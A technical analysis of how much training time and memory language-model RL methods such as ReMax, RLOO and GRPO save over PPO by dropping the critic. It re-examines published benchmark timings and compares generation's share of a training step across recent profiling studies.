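Measurements by Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, suggest that f can be quite small. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems with eight A100 GPUs. When they raised the number of responses per GPU from 8 to 512, generation time per token fell by a factor of 21. That is 64 times as many responses, so total generation time only about tripled if response lengths stayed the same. Each doubling therefore added about 20% on average. The table compares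 speed-ups over PPO for the same number of trained responses:

| Generation share g | RLOO or GRPO | ReMax, greedy response adds 20% | ReMax, greedy response generated separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 0.94 | 0.59 |

At 20%, ReMax breaks even with PPO at a generation share of about 71%, compared with 33% when the greedy response runs separately.

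This spare capacity is limited. Xu and colleagues found no further gain per token beyond 512 responses per GPU. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four A40 GPUs and found that generation time grew in proportion to the number of responses above a certain batch size. Above that size, doubling the responses doubles the generation time, so ReMax's original timing model applies again.

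Long responses use up the capacity sooner because their caches are larger. *The Energy Cost of Reasoning* (2025) measured 32-billion-parameter models on a coding benchmark where responses averaged about 6,600 tokens, and throughput levelled off at a batch of about 128. On mathematics problems with shorter responses, throughput kept rising with batch size. The greedy response therefore adds the least time when responses are short and batches are small. Short responses also keep t_gen low.

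Generating all the responses at once takes less time than generating them in turn, but it needs more memory because all the KV caches have to be on the GPUs together. If the critic would otherwise stay loaded, dropping it makes room for the additional caches.

A developer could also sample several responses to each prompt and compare them all with one greedy response. With eight sampled responses, the greedy one adds 12.5% to the text generated, instead of the 100% it adds with one sampled response.

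### Group sampling: fixed trajectories or fixed prompts

Whether RLOO and GRPO generate more text than PPO depends on whether the developer fixes the number of trajectories or the number of prompts. Suppose PPO trains on 1,024 prompts per step with one response each:

| Method | Prompts per step | Responses generated | Responses trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| GRPO, G = 16, same number of trajectories | 64 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
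| GRPO, G = 16, same number of prompts | 1,024 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| ReMax | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,024 |

If the methods use the same total number of trajectories, GRPO generates no additional text and the formula 2/(1 + g) applies. Wei and colleagues compare them this way, matching the number of trajectories in each policy update. GRPO generates G times as much text if the number of prompts is held fixed instead. Srivastava and Aggarwal are referring to this second case when they write that GRPO turns part of the critic's overhead into generation.

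Generating 16 times as many responses makes each step much longer, but the step also trains on 16 times as many. If every part of the step grows in proportion, trajectories per second are still 2/(1 + g) times PPO's. RLOO and GRPO train on every response in the group, whereas ReMax trains on only half of the responses it generates in this example.

PPO runs often sample several responses per prompt, as GRPO does. *Unlocking the Critic* trained its PPO model on 128 prompts per step with eight responses each, so switching to GRPO with the same settings would not require generating more text.

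If the number of trajectories per step is fixed, larger groups leave fewer prompts in each step, which can affect how fast the model learns. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that at a fixed batch size, it is better to use more responses per problem and fewer problems as the compute budget grows. When the problems were hard, the number per batch still had to stay above a minimum. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 64 responses per prompt with 5. The model learned faster per training example with 64, but needed less computation early in training with 5, and final performance was similar. A large group is therefore a poor choice if it requires more text per step and the extra responses add little to what the model learns.

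Some variants of GRPO also generate text that they do not train on. DAPO discards groups in which every response earns the same reward and samples other prompts to replace them. According to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), this takes about three to six times as many samples per batch as other algorithms. If generation takes 30% of a PPO step and tripling the samples triples that time, the critic-free step takes 25% longer than PPO's (0.9 for generation + 0.35 for the rest = 1.25). Generation time would grow less if the GPUs had spare capacity for the extra samples.

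Xu and colleagues discard responses for the opposite reason, to shorten the update. In their setup, updates ran out of memory above 32 responses per GPU, while generation kept getting faster per token up to 512. They generated large groups of responses and trained only on those whose rewards differed most. This method reached ordinary GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast.

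## The benchmarks published with ReMax and RLOO

The benchmarks published with ReMax and Hugging Face's RLOO trainer compare each method's speed with PPO's. ReMax was reported to be about 1.6 times as fast as PPO, and RLOO up to three times as fast. Removing the critic cannot explain speed-ups this large. Only PPO used offloading in the ReMax comparison. In the RLOO comparison, PPO probably trained more times on each batch, but the settings in the published commands do not explain the whole speed difference.

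### ReMax on four GPUs and on one

Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a dialogue dataset, using DeepSpeed-Chat and 80 GB A800 GPUs. Both methods used ZeRO stage 2 and activation checkpointing, and trained once on each batch. The frozen reference and reward models stayed in CPU memory until a step needed them. For each setting, they raised the batch size until the GPUs ran out of memory, then reported times for the largest batch that fitted. An epoch is one pass over about 33,000 samples of 512 tokens. "Offloading" in the table refers only to the optimizer states of the trained networks.

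| GPUs | Offloading | Method | Largest batch | Generation per step | Updates per step | One epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | PPO | Out of memory | – | – | – |
| 4 | No | ReMax | 96 | 9.2 s | 4.0 s | 1.8 h |
| 4 | Yes | PPO | 112 | 4.7 s | 24.6 s | 2.9 h |
| 4 | Yes | ReMax | 152 | 10.4 s | 14.0 s | 2.0 h |
| 1 | No | PPO | Out of memory | – | – | – |
| 1 | No | ReMax | Out of memory | – | – | – |
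| 1 | Yes | PPO | 30 | 5.2 s | 30.4 s | 12.8 h |
| 1 | Yes | ReMax | 38 | 11.0 s | 16.7 s | 9.1 h |

The 1.6-fold speed-up compares PPO with offloading (2.9 hours) to ReMax without it (1.8 hours). When both methods offload, ReMax is 1.45 times as fast as PPO on four GPUs and 1.41 times as fast on one. The 1.6-fold figure is fair for a developer who owns exactly four of these GPUs, because PPO cannot run any faster on them, but it overstates how much training time the critic itself adds.

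The memory formulas reproduce the out-of-memory results. Under ZeRO stage 2 with four GPUs, each trained 6.74-billion-parameter network takes about 37 GB per GPU. Before counting activations or the KV cache, PPO's two trained networks therefore need 74 of each GPU's 80 GB, while ReMax's single trained network leaves more than half the memory free. On one GPU, even a single trained network needs 108 GB.

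Li and colleagues did not report peak memory at this size, so the largest batch is their only measurement of the memory saving. With offloading, the largest batch is 36% larger for ReMax on four GPUs and 27% larger on one. Both increases are much smaller than the calculated 46% memory saving might suggest, partly because offloading has already moved most of the critic's data off the GPU.

### How much of PPO's time went to offloading

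The table makes it possible to estimate the cost of offloading. Without it, ReMax took 4.0 seconds to update one network on a batch of 96, or 24 samples per GPU. Suppose that the computation grows in proportion to the number of samples per GPU and that PPO's critic takes as long to update as the policy. Whatever remains of the measured update time is then the cost of offloading:

| Run with offloading | Measured update time | Estimated computation | Remainder per network |
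|---|---|---|---|
| ReMax, 4 GPUs | 14.0 s | 6.3 s | 7.7 s |
| PPO, 4 GPUs | 24.6 s | 9.3 s for two networks | 7.6 s |
| ReMax, 1 GPU | 16.7 s | 6.3 s | 10.4 s |
| PPO, 1 GPU | 30.4 s | 10.0 s for two networks | 10.2 s |

The remainders for PPO and ReMax agree to within 0.2 seconds on both machines, which suggests the two assumptions are about right. By this estimate, offloading took roughly 15 of the 24.6 seconds that PPO spent on updates with four GPUs. Li and colleagues note that ReMax gains more on machines that read memory slowly.

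Freed memory can speed up training by allowing a larger batch, because offloading takes nearly as long for a small batch as for a large one, and a larger batch spreads that time over more samples. Dividing the epoch times by the number of steps gives about 35 seconds for a whole PPO step with offloading, including roughly 6 seconds of scoring and other work. Interpolating between ReMax's two batch sizes on four GPUs gives about 28 seconds for a ReMax step with offloading at PPO's batch size of 112.

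| Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Replace PPO with ReMax, same batch, both offloading | About 1.25 |
| Raise ReMax's batch from 112 to 152 | About 1.16 |
| Stop offloading, which lowers the batch to 96 | 1.11 |
| All three together | 1.61 |

The first two rows are estimates based on epoch times rounded to a tenth of an hour. Even the 1.25 includes about 7.6 seconds per step for offloading the critic's optimizer states, which is unnecessary on a machine with enough GPU memory.

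### PPO on a machine with enough memory

Li and colleagues did not test PPO without offloading on more GPUs. Eight would probably have been enough, because the two trained networks would then take about 51 GB per GPU. ReMax's own timings allow a rough extrapolation to a machine that has the same speed as the four GPUs but more memory. PPO generates one response per prompt where ReMax generates two, so its generation would take half of 9.2 seconds, or 4.6. Its two updates would take 4.0 seconds each:

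$$\text{PPO} = 4.6 + 2 \times 4.0 = 12.6 \text{ s}$$

$$\text{ReMax} = 9.2 + 4.0 = 13.2 \text{ s}$$

By this extrapolation, ReMax's speed advantage disappears once PPO fits in memory without offloading. The estimate of 4.6 seconds is plausible, since PPO took 4.7 seconds to generate a slightly larger batch. Generation would take up 37% of the PPO step, just above the one-third at which the two methods would be equally fast under the ReMax timing model. The sum leaves out scoring, which took a similar time under both methods.

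ReMax lost the advantage because it generated its greedy and sampled responses in two separate calls, which made its generation time about double PPO's. The GPUs had spare capacity, since raising ReMax's batch by 58%, from 96 to 152, lengthened generation by only 13%. If that trend continues to 192 responses, generating the greedy and sampled responses together would take about 5.6 seconds, only 22% longer than the sampled ones alone.

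| Method, batch of 96, no offloading | Generation | Updates | Total | Speed-up over PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (extrapolated) | 4.6 s | 8.0 s | 12.6 s | 1 |
| ReMax (measured) | 9.2 s | 4.0 s | 13.2 s | 0.95 |
| ReMax, responses generated together (extrapolated) | 5.6 s | 4.0 s | 9.6 s | 1.31 |
| RLOO or GRPO, same number of responses (extrapolated) | 4.6 s | 4.0 s | 8.6 s | 1.47 |

Removing the critic would therefore still save time on this hardware, but the published version of ReMax spends the saving on its baseline.

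### A shorter greedy response

Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation needed for the baseline. In a variant called ReMax-fast, they cut the greedy response off at 128 tokens instead of 256 and left the sampled response unchanged. The gradient stays unbiased, though it may become noisier.

| Setting | PPO | ReMax | ReMax-fast | ReMax-fast over PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GPUs, only PPO offloads | 2.9 h | 1.8 h | 1.4 h | 2.1 times as fast |
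| 4 GPUs, all offload | 2.9 h | 2.0 h | 1.6 h | 1.8 times |
| 1 GPU, all offload | 12.8 h | 9.1 h | 6.4 h | 2.0 times |

The highest four-GPU figure again mixes the two offloading settings. A ReMax-fast step would take 10.6 seconds (6.8 for generation and 3.8 for the update), about 1.2 times as fast as the extrapolated PPO step of 12.6 seconds. An epoch of ReMax-fast takes 1.4 hours, the same time Li and colleagues report for DPO, which trains on stored pairs of responses and generates no text.

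Rewards with the 128-token limit were comparable to those of ordinary ReMax, but a 64-token limit made them significantly worse. The shortcut relies on a reward model that can score unfinished text sensibly. In one example, a complete answer scored 0.55 and its truncated version scored 0.18, a small difference given that rewards within a batch differed by more than 20 points. With an answer checker for mathematics, the baseline would be zero for nearly every prompt, because a truncated response would usually contain no final answer.

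The one-GPU result also suggests how noisy these timings are. Shortening the greedy response should not affect the policy update, because the policy never trains on that response. Yet the update time fell from 16.7 to 13.1 seconds, a larger drop than the 3.0 seconds saved in generation, so differences of a few seconds on one GPU may not mean much. All the step timings come from the first 50 steps of a run, so they miss any change in response length later in training.

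### The GPT-2 test

In a side experiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The model generated 48 tokens to follow the opening of each review, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. ReMax reached a comparable reward 2.2 times as fast as PPO.

Here PPO trained four times on each batch, compared with once in the Llama-2 experiments, and Li and colleagues attribute the speed-up to this difference. Four passes mean eight network updates per PPO step, against one for ReMax. If both methods needed the same number of steps, a 2.2-fold speed-up under the timing model would imply that generation took about 1.7 times as long as one network update. A PPO step with a single pass would then be about 16% shorter than a ReMax step, though PPO might need more steps because it would learn less from each batch. Even so, the 2.2-fold figure mostly reflects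 the number of passes, which the developer chooses, so it is a poor measure of how much time a critic adds.

### Did ReMax reach the same quality?

Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with ReMax and PPO, using the same learning rate and KL coefficient for both. They plotted the reward on 500 test prompts at 20 points during the epoch, and ReMax reached a level comparable with PPO's. Since both runs lasted one epoch and ended at similar rewards, the 1.6-fold speed-up on those four GPUs is also roughly how much faster ReMax reached that reward.

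GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning, on 805 prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark. It preferred ReMax's answers 81.4% of the time and PPO's 78.3%. The gap of 3.1 points is about 1.5 standard errors if the two rates are treated as independent, so the result is good evidence that ReMax was not much worse than PPO but weak evidence that it was better.

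The ReMax paper's best-known result is a Mistral-7B model that beat an older OpenAI model on 94.78% of AlpacaEval prompts. Li and colleagues report no PPO run for comparison with it. They write that PPO might achieve similar results but would need more tuning and computation than they had available.

### The RLOO announcement

Hugging Face compared RLOO and PPO on Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The models summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The text of its announcement gives memory and speed ratios but not the number of GPUs or the batch sizes, and refers readers to the documentation for the commands.

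Its largest claimed savings, 70% of memory and a threefold speed-up, both exceed the calculated limits on what removing a critic the same size as the policy can save. A 70% cut from PPO's 36 bytes per parameter would leave about 11, less than the 16 needed to train the policy alone. Including activation memory does not make the 70% figure possible, because the policy needs its own activations with or without a critic.

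The commands appear in two Hugging Face documentation pages from 2024, *RLOO Trainer* and *PPOv2 Trainer*. Several of the settings below depend on gradient accumulation, which means adding up gradients from several small batches before changing the weights.

| Setting | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| Sharding at 1B | ZeRO stage 2 | ZeRO stage 2 |
| Sharding at 6.9B | ZeRO stage 3 | ZeRO stage 3 |
| Responses per GPU processed at once | 16 at 1B, 1 at 6.9B | 16 at 1B, 1 at 6.9B |
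| Small batches accumulated per weight update | 4 at 1B, 64 at 6.9B | 16 at 1B, 256 at 6.9B |
| Responses per GPU in each weight update | 64 | 256 |
| Training passes over each batch | Default | 2 |
| Total responses at 1B | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total responses at 6.9B | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The number of training passes over each response could explain much of the speed-up. The PPO commands do not set this number, so the default applies, which is four in the 2026 version of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*. If the default was already four in June 2024, PPO made twice as many passes as RLOO.

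PPO needs 8PT operations for its four scoring passes and 12PT for each training pass over the batch, while RLOO needs 6PT for scoring and 6PT for each training pass.

| PPO passes | RLOO passes | Greatest possible speed-up | Generation share that would give a threefold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | Impossible |
| 4 | 2 | 3.1 | About 2% |
| 4 | 1 | 4.7 | About 15% |

With four passes against two, the twofold speed-up at 1B is easy to explain because it would follow if generation took about a quarter of the PPO step. The threefold speed-up at 6.9B would require generation to take only about 2% of the step. Generation could take a small share, since summaries are much shorter than the posts they summarise, but 2% is hard to believe because the model still writes one token at a time.

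The table includes the last row because the documentation's RLOO page is inconsistent. Its text describes the method as PPO with a single pass and a single minibatch, "which is how we implement RLOO in TRL", but its commands set both to two. If the timed RLOO run used one pass, that would be enough to explain the threefold figure.

Other differences seem less important for speed. RLOO updates the weights a quarter as often per pass, which saves some of the fixed work done at each update, but at 6.9B that work is spread over 64 forward and backward passes. PPO's 6.9B command covers a tenth as many responses, so the two commands' total runtimes can't be compared without adjustment. Both trainers log responses processed per second, which would be a better comparison, but the announcement's text does not report it.

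It is also uncertain whether these commands produced the charts. Both pages describe the 6.9B experiment as "still TBD" because the runs lost their computing resources, yet the announcement reports results at that size.

The published commands do not explain why the memory saving exceeds one half. Sharding is the same for both methods, neither command requests offloading, and both process the same number of responses at once. Gradient accumulation barely affects peak memory, and extra passes reuse the same memory. The charts may show reserved memory, which Zhou and colleagues found could be roughly double what live data occupies, and PPO's code may have left more of it unused.

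According to the *TRL documentation*, Hugging Face later refactored its RLOO trainer, so the 2024 figures are for a version that developers no longer install by default.

### The quality of the RLOO models

In the announcement, GPT-4 preferred the 6.9B RLOO model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 78.7% of the time, with two responses per prompt. The text compares this with RLOO's scores in the original paper and gives no PPO score at that size. The evidence on equal quality is better at 1B, where the documentation reports both methods after a million responses each:

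| Judge of the 1B models | Before reinforcement learning | RLOO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (announcement) | 21.3% | 40.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 (2024 documentation) | 34.4% | 53.2% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o mini (2026 documentation) | 33.0% | – | 64.7% |

Scores from different rows are not comparable, because changing the judge shifts the result by more than 10 points for similar models. Only the middle row compares RLOO with PPO, and the two differ there by 4 summaries in 1,000. At 1B, a twofold gain in throughput would therefore have meant reaching the same quality in half the time. PPO might have reached that quality with fewer passes over each batch, though, which would narrow the difference in training time.

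RLOO's result is more surprising because the announcement describes a numerical problem that affects RLOO more than PPO. The log-probabilities recorded during generation differ slightly from those that the training code computes for the same tokens in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. PPO's clipping compares them token by token, so it discards the gradient for only about 3% of the data. RLOO treats the whole response as one action, which multiplies the small differences together. In Hugging Face's example, the ratio between the two probabilities of a ten-token response should have been 1 because the policy had not changed, but it was 12.2, far outside the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

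As a result, RLOO discarded the gradient from about 20 to 40% of each batch. Generating and processing those responses took time without changing the policy. A threefold gain in responses per second is therefore a gain of only about 1.9 to 2.5 times in responses that contribute a gradient. RLOO still matched PPO at 1B after the same number of responses, and it might have done better if the problem had been fixed.

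### What the original RLOO paper measured

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the efficiency of RLOO with that of RAFT, which generates several responses to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the best one. RLOO with two responses per prompt matched or beat RAFT with four, using half as many samples. Ahmadian and colleagues did not time RLOO or PPO, and RAFT trains no critic either, so the experiment doesn't show how much memory or time is saved by removing the critic.

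"Back to Basics", the RLOO paper, compares the quality of RLOO's answers with PPO's on TL;DR and on a dialogue dataset called HH. GPT-4 judged the answers against reference responses. All the reinforcement-learning methods took two gradient steps per batch, so PPO had no extra training passes.

| Method | Trains a value baseline? | TL;DR, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
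| RLOO, 4 responses | No | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 responses | No | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | No | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Yes | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | Yes | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

RLOO beat PPO in every column, but it probably generated more text. Its sample count doubles when the number of responses per prompt goes from two to four at the same number of steps, which implies that the batch size counts prompts. If PPO generated one response per prompt, RLOO with four responses generated and trained on four times as many per step. If generation takes 30% of PPO's step time and the GPUs have no spare capacity, such a step would take about 2.6 times as long as PPO's, even though RLOO has no critic.

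REINFORCE with a moving average is the more useful comparison for cost. Its baseline is the average of all rewards so far in training, so it needs neither a critic nor a second response. It beat PPO in every column. Based on the operation counts, it would also have been faster per step if the responses were equally long.

Most of PPO's deficit does not come from training a critic, however. Vanilla policy gradient also trains a value baseline, but it uses the complete return (λ = 1) and drops clipping. On HH with Llama-7B, it scored 20.3 points above PPO and only 3.0 points below REINFORCE. In a separate test on that model, Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO's reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 towards 0. PPO might therefore have scored higher with a better λ. They also tried fewer learning rates for PPO (two) than for RLOO (three).

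Differences in response length would have made training times for these runs hard to compare. On HH with Llama-7B, the PPO model's answers averaged 16.5 tokens and RLOO's about 60. Shorter answers take less time to generate and train on, so PPO could have finished its steps sooner while producing much worse answers.

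## How much of a training step is generation

The larger the share of a training step that goes to generation (usually called "rollout" in papers on training systems), the less time a developer saves by dropping the critic. In the ReMax benchmark, where responses had at most 256 tokens, PPO spent about 13% of its step generating text, or an estimated 37% without the time spent on offloading. Reasoning models and agents generate far more text, and generation took from 50% to over 95% of the step in profiles from 2025 and 2026.

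### Why generation is slow

*Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025), the paper on Alibaba's training library ROLL, divides text generation into two phases. During prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt at once, and its arithmetic speed is the main limit. Decoding is usually limited by memory bandwidth, because the GPU must reread the weights and the KV cache for each new token.

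*PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured prefill and decoding times while a 30-billion-parameter model worked on tasks from SWE-bench, a software-engineering benchmark. In one stretch of the run, decoding accounted for 3.3% of the tokens but 73.5% of the time, and prefill accounted for the rest. A decoded token therefore took about 80 times as long as a prefilled one.

Decoding becomes less efficient as a step goes on. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientRollout*, approximate the time to add one token to every unfinished response as

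$$\max\left(\frac{\text{bytes read}}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\ \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{arithmetic speed}}\right).$$

With a full batch, the arithmetic can take longer than reading the weights from memory. As responses finish, there is less arithmetic to do, but reading the weights takes just as long. In this late phase, multiplying by the weights took about 90% of the time per token. Attention, which uses the KV cache, took less than a tenth as long as that multiplication.

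### Waiting for the longest response

In synchronous training, the update starts only when every response in the batch is complete, and response lengths vary widely. *APRIL* (2025) reports that more than half of the responses on three datasets ended within a few thousand tokens, while the longest came close to the maximum length, which was 32,768 tokens for one dataset.

*TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports a workload in which the median response had 77 tokens and the 99th percentile had 2,664. Across the paper's workloads, generation engines sat idle for 17 to 33% of the generation phase with a 14-billion-parameter model and 57% with a 32-billion-parameter model. In *History Rhymes* (2025), the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

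Better scheduling at the start hardly helps, because no scheduler can split one response among several engines. Gholipour and colleagues gave a scheduler the exact length of every response in advance, and its finishing time was within 0.2% of the ordinary scheduler's.

Their profiles include this waiting in generation time. With the 32-billion-parameter model, generation took 55% of the step. If the engines had divided the same work perfectly, generation would have taken about 34%.

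Uneven response lengths raise generation's share of a training step because generation time depends heavily on the longest response, while training time depends on the total number of tokens. Response length alone does not explain the figures from Gholipour and colleagues, although they write that the share grows with length. On competition mathematics with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the median response had 5,434 tokens and generation took 66% of the step. On a mixture of tasks, the median was only 366 tokens, yet generation took 76%, probably because a few responses ran past 6,000. They also write that doubling the limit on the mathematics problems raised the share, but their reported times show that it fell to 62%, because generation time grew by a factor of 3.0 and the rest of the step by a factor of 3.6.

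### Short responses and faster engines

Most published profiles come from runs without a critic, but *ReaL* profiles a full PPO step, with a policy and a critic of 7 billion parameters each, on 16 H100 GPUs. The test used artificial prompts and made every response exactly 1,024 tokens long, so no engine had to wait for a long response.

| Part of the PPO step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Generation | 44.2 |
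| Reward model and reference model | 14.9 |
| Critic forward pass | 6.8 |
| Critic update | 24.3 |
| Policy update | 24.7 |
| Everything else | 7.7 |
| Total | 122.6 |

Generation takes 36% of this step. The critic takes 31.1 seconds, so removing it would make the step 1.34 times as fast. The formula 2/(1 + g) gives 1.47 because it assumes the critic takes half of the time outside generation, but here it takes 40%. Excluding the unexplained 7.7 seconds raises that share to 44%, which matches the operation count for a step with both frozen models but no separate pass for the old log-probabilities.

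Removing a smaller critic saves less time. In a second profile, with a 70-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter critic on 128 GPUs, the critic took 48.2 of the step's 546.8 seconds. Removing it would make the step only 1.10 times as fast.

The 44.2-second generation time depends on CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations once and replay it for each token, so the CPU doesn't have to launch every operation again. Without them, generation took 104.6 seconds and the whole step took 183.0 seconds. The speed-up from removing the critic would then fall from 1.34 times to 1.20 times.

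DeepSpeed-Chat, the 2023 framework that produced the ReMax timings, used the same library for generation and training. Its "Hybrid Engine" rearranged a sharded policy before generation so that the GPUs shared each matrix multiplication, then restored it for the update. The 13% generation share in the ReMax benchmark was low because the responses were short and offloading slowed the updates, so it is a poor guide to newer runs.

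Later frameworks hand generation to a dedicated engine such as vLLM, which manages the KV cache more carefully and fills places in the batch as they become free. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, compared vLLM with Hugging Face's transformers, a general-purpose library widely used for training:

| Test | transformers | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model, 128-token responses | Baseline | 12 times as fast |
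| 8B model, up to 1,024 tokens, preliminary test | Baseline | About 20 times as fast |
| 1,024 responses to school mathematics problems | About 60 s on four A100s | About 11.5 s on one A100 |

The difference in the last row is about 21 times per GPU. A faster generation engine makes the critic a larger share of the step time. When Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot without a critic, vLLM took 21 seconds to generate each batch and the update took 33 seconds. Generation was 39% of the step, so dropping the critic from the equivalent PPO run would give a speed-up of about 1.61 times. If generation had taken 20 times as long, it would have been 93% of the step and the speed-up would have been 1.07 times.

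The chatbot run used online DPO, which generates pairs of responses and trains the policy to prefer the better one. Noukhovitch and colleagues also trained the chatbot with PPO on the same eight H100s. PPO took 507 minutes and online DPO took 213, a ratio of 2.4, while the formula predicts 1.61. They explain that the critic takes time to train and uses memory, which forced them to use smaller batches. Overlapping generation with training saved 61 minutes for PPO and 59 for online DPO, so generation probably took about the same time in both runs, and the extra time came mainly from the updates. The critic isn't the only difference between the runs, because the two methods have different training objectives and the PPO model wrote shorter answers. Still, the comparison shows that the critic's memory use can make the saving larger than the formula predicts.

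In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model learned school mathematics with responses of up to 512 tokens. Generation took 12.2 seconds of a 25.5-second step, or 48%. The run generated four responses per question but trained on only the best and the worst. RLOO or GRPO would train on all four. If that doubled the update time, generation would take about a third of the step.

### Long reasoning responses

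Kim and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems using GRPO, vLLM and eight A100 GPUs. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, generation took 62% of each training step's time for Qwen2.5-7B, 57% for Qwen2.5-14B and 68% for Llama-3.1-8B. A larger model does not necessarily spend a larger share of the step on generation, because its updates also take longer. *SRT* (2026) reports an average generation share of 65% across four algorithms for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

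*History Rhymes* reports the highest shares. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, generation took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. With limits of 32,000 or more, it took over 95%. Gholipour and colleagues measured only 62% with a similar limit, so the token limit alone is a poor predictor of the share. The share also depends on the number of GPUs assigned to each stage, the engine and the spread of lengths.

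Generation's share of a training step can also change during a run. In one case in *History Rhymes*, the average response grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps. A profile of the first few steps would miss most of that growth.

New methods for faster generation, by contrast, reduce its share of the training step, so dropping a critic saves a larger fraction of the time. Kim and colleagues used a compressed copy of the policy to propose several tokens at a time, which the full policy then checked in parallel. With Qwen2.5-7B, this cut generation from 82.4 to 62.4 seconds and its share of the step from 62% to 56%. The speed-up from dropping a critic would therefore be 1.44 instead of 1.38. Gholipour and colleagues moved unfinished responses between engines and stopped some of the longest ones early. In their mathematics run with the 16,384-token limit, generation fell from 62% to 53%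 of the step, which would raise the speed-up from 1.38 to 1.47.

### Agents and tool time

An agent alternates between writing text and waiting for an outside program, such as a code sandbox. Many profiles count both as generation. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to play a simple navigation game and carry out simulated household tasks. The rollout stage, including the time spent on the environment, took over 70% of the training step. Three quarters of the trajectories finished within the first 30% of that stage, and the GPUs spent much of the remaining time waiting for the other trajectories to finish.

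Tool calls also make timing uneven. In *Heddle*'s (2026) profile of a coding agent, the slowest trajectory took more than four times as long as the median, and both text generation and tool calls contributed to the spread.

When a model uses tools during training, some of the time outside generation goes to running those tools, so the generation share alone can overstate the speed-up from dropping the critic. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench with 32 H800 GPUs. A step without failures took 366 seconds, of which text generation took 54%, training 23% and starting the software environments 15%. If a critic doubled the training time, dropping it would give a speed-up of 1.23. Counting all the time outside generation as training would raise that estimate to 1.46.

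Environments also fail, about once in every ten steps in production. Steps with failures rose to an average of 513 seconds, and starting environments took 78% of their rollout stage. If training still took about 84 seconds, dropping a critic would speed up such a step by a factor of only 1.16.

Rollout time falls slowly as GPUs are added. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench, with eight GPUs for training and 16 to 32 for rollout. Going from 16 to 24 rollout GPUs cut rollout time by 10.3%. Even with 32, rollout accounted for 81.8% of the time. They estimated that with unlimited GPUs, rollout would still take 216 seconds, compared with 164 for training, because each trajectory has to be generated turn by turn.

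### The largest speed-up in each setting

The table shows the largest speed-up that removing a critic could give, calculated from these shares, if the batch size stayed the same and the stages ran one after another. The two *ReaL* rows use the measured critic times. For the other rows, the speed-up is 2 − h, where h is generation's share of a step without a critic, on the assumption that a critic would double the time spent on everything else. The *RollArt* row is an exception, and doubles only the training time.

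| Source | Task and response length | Model, engine and hardware | Generation share | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReaL* | Artificial data, 1,024 tokens | 7B with 7B critic, own engine, 16 H100s | 36% | 1.34 |
| *ReaL* | Artificial data, 1,024 tokens | 70B with 7B critic, own engine, 128 H100s | 44% | 1.10 |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues | Chat, about 290 tokens on average | Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM, 8 H100s | 39% | 1.61 |
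| Noukhovitch and colleagues | School mathematics, up to 512 | Rho-1B, vLLM, 4 L40s | 48% | 1.52 |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Replayed lengths, median 77 | Qwen3-14B, vLLM, 16 Ascend 910Cs | 50% | 1.50 |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Mixed tasks, median 366 | Qwen3-14B, vLLM, 16 Ascend 910Cs | 76% | 1.24 |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Competition mathematics, up to 8,192 or 16,384 | Qwen3-14B, vLLM, 16 Ascend 910Cs | 66% or 62% | 1.34 or 1.38 |
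| Kim and colleagues | Mathematics, up to about 8,000 | 7B to 14B, vLLM, 8 A100s | 57 to 68% | 1.32 to 1.43 |
| *SRT* | Average of four algorithms | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65% | 1.35 |
| *History Rhymes* | Code, up to 16,000 | Coding model | 84% | 1.16 |
| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics, up to 16,000 | Mathematics model | 91% | 1.09 |
| *History Rhymes* | Up to 32,000 or more | Reasoning models | Over 95% | Under 1.05 |
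| Gao and colleagues in *ROSE* | Agents, up to 32,000, tool time included | Qwen3-8B and 32B, ROLL, 16 H800s | Over 70% | Under 1.30 |
| Gao and colleagues in *RollArt* | Coding agent, up to 32,000, tool time separate | Qwen3-8B, 32 H800s | 54% | 1.23 |
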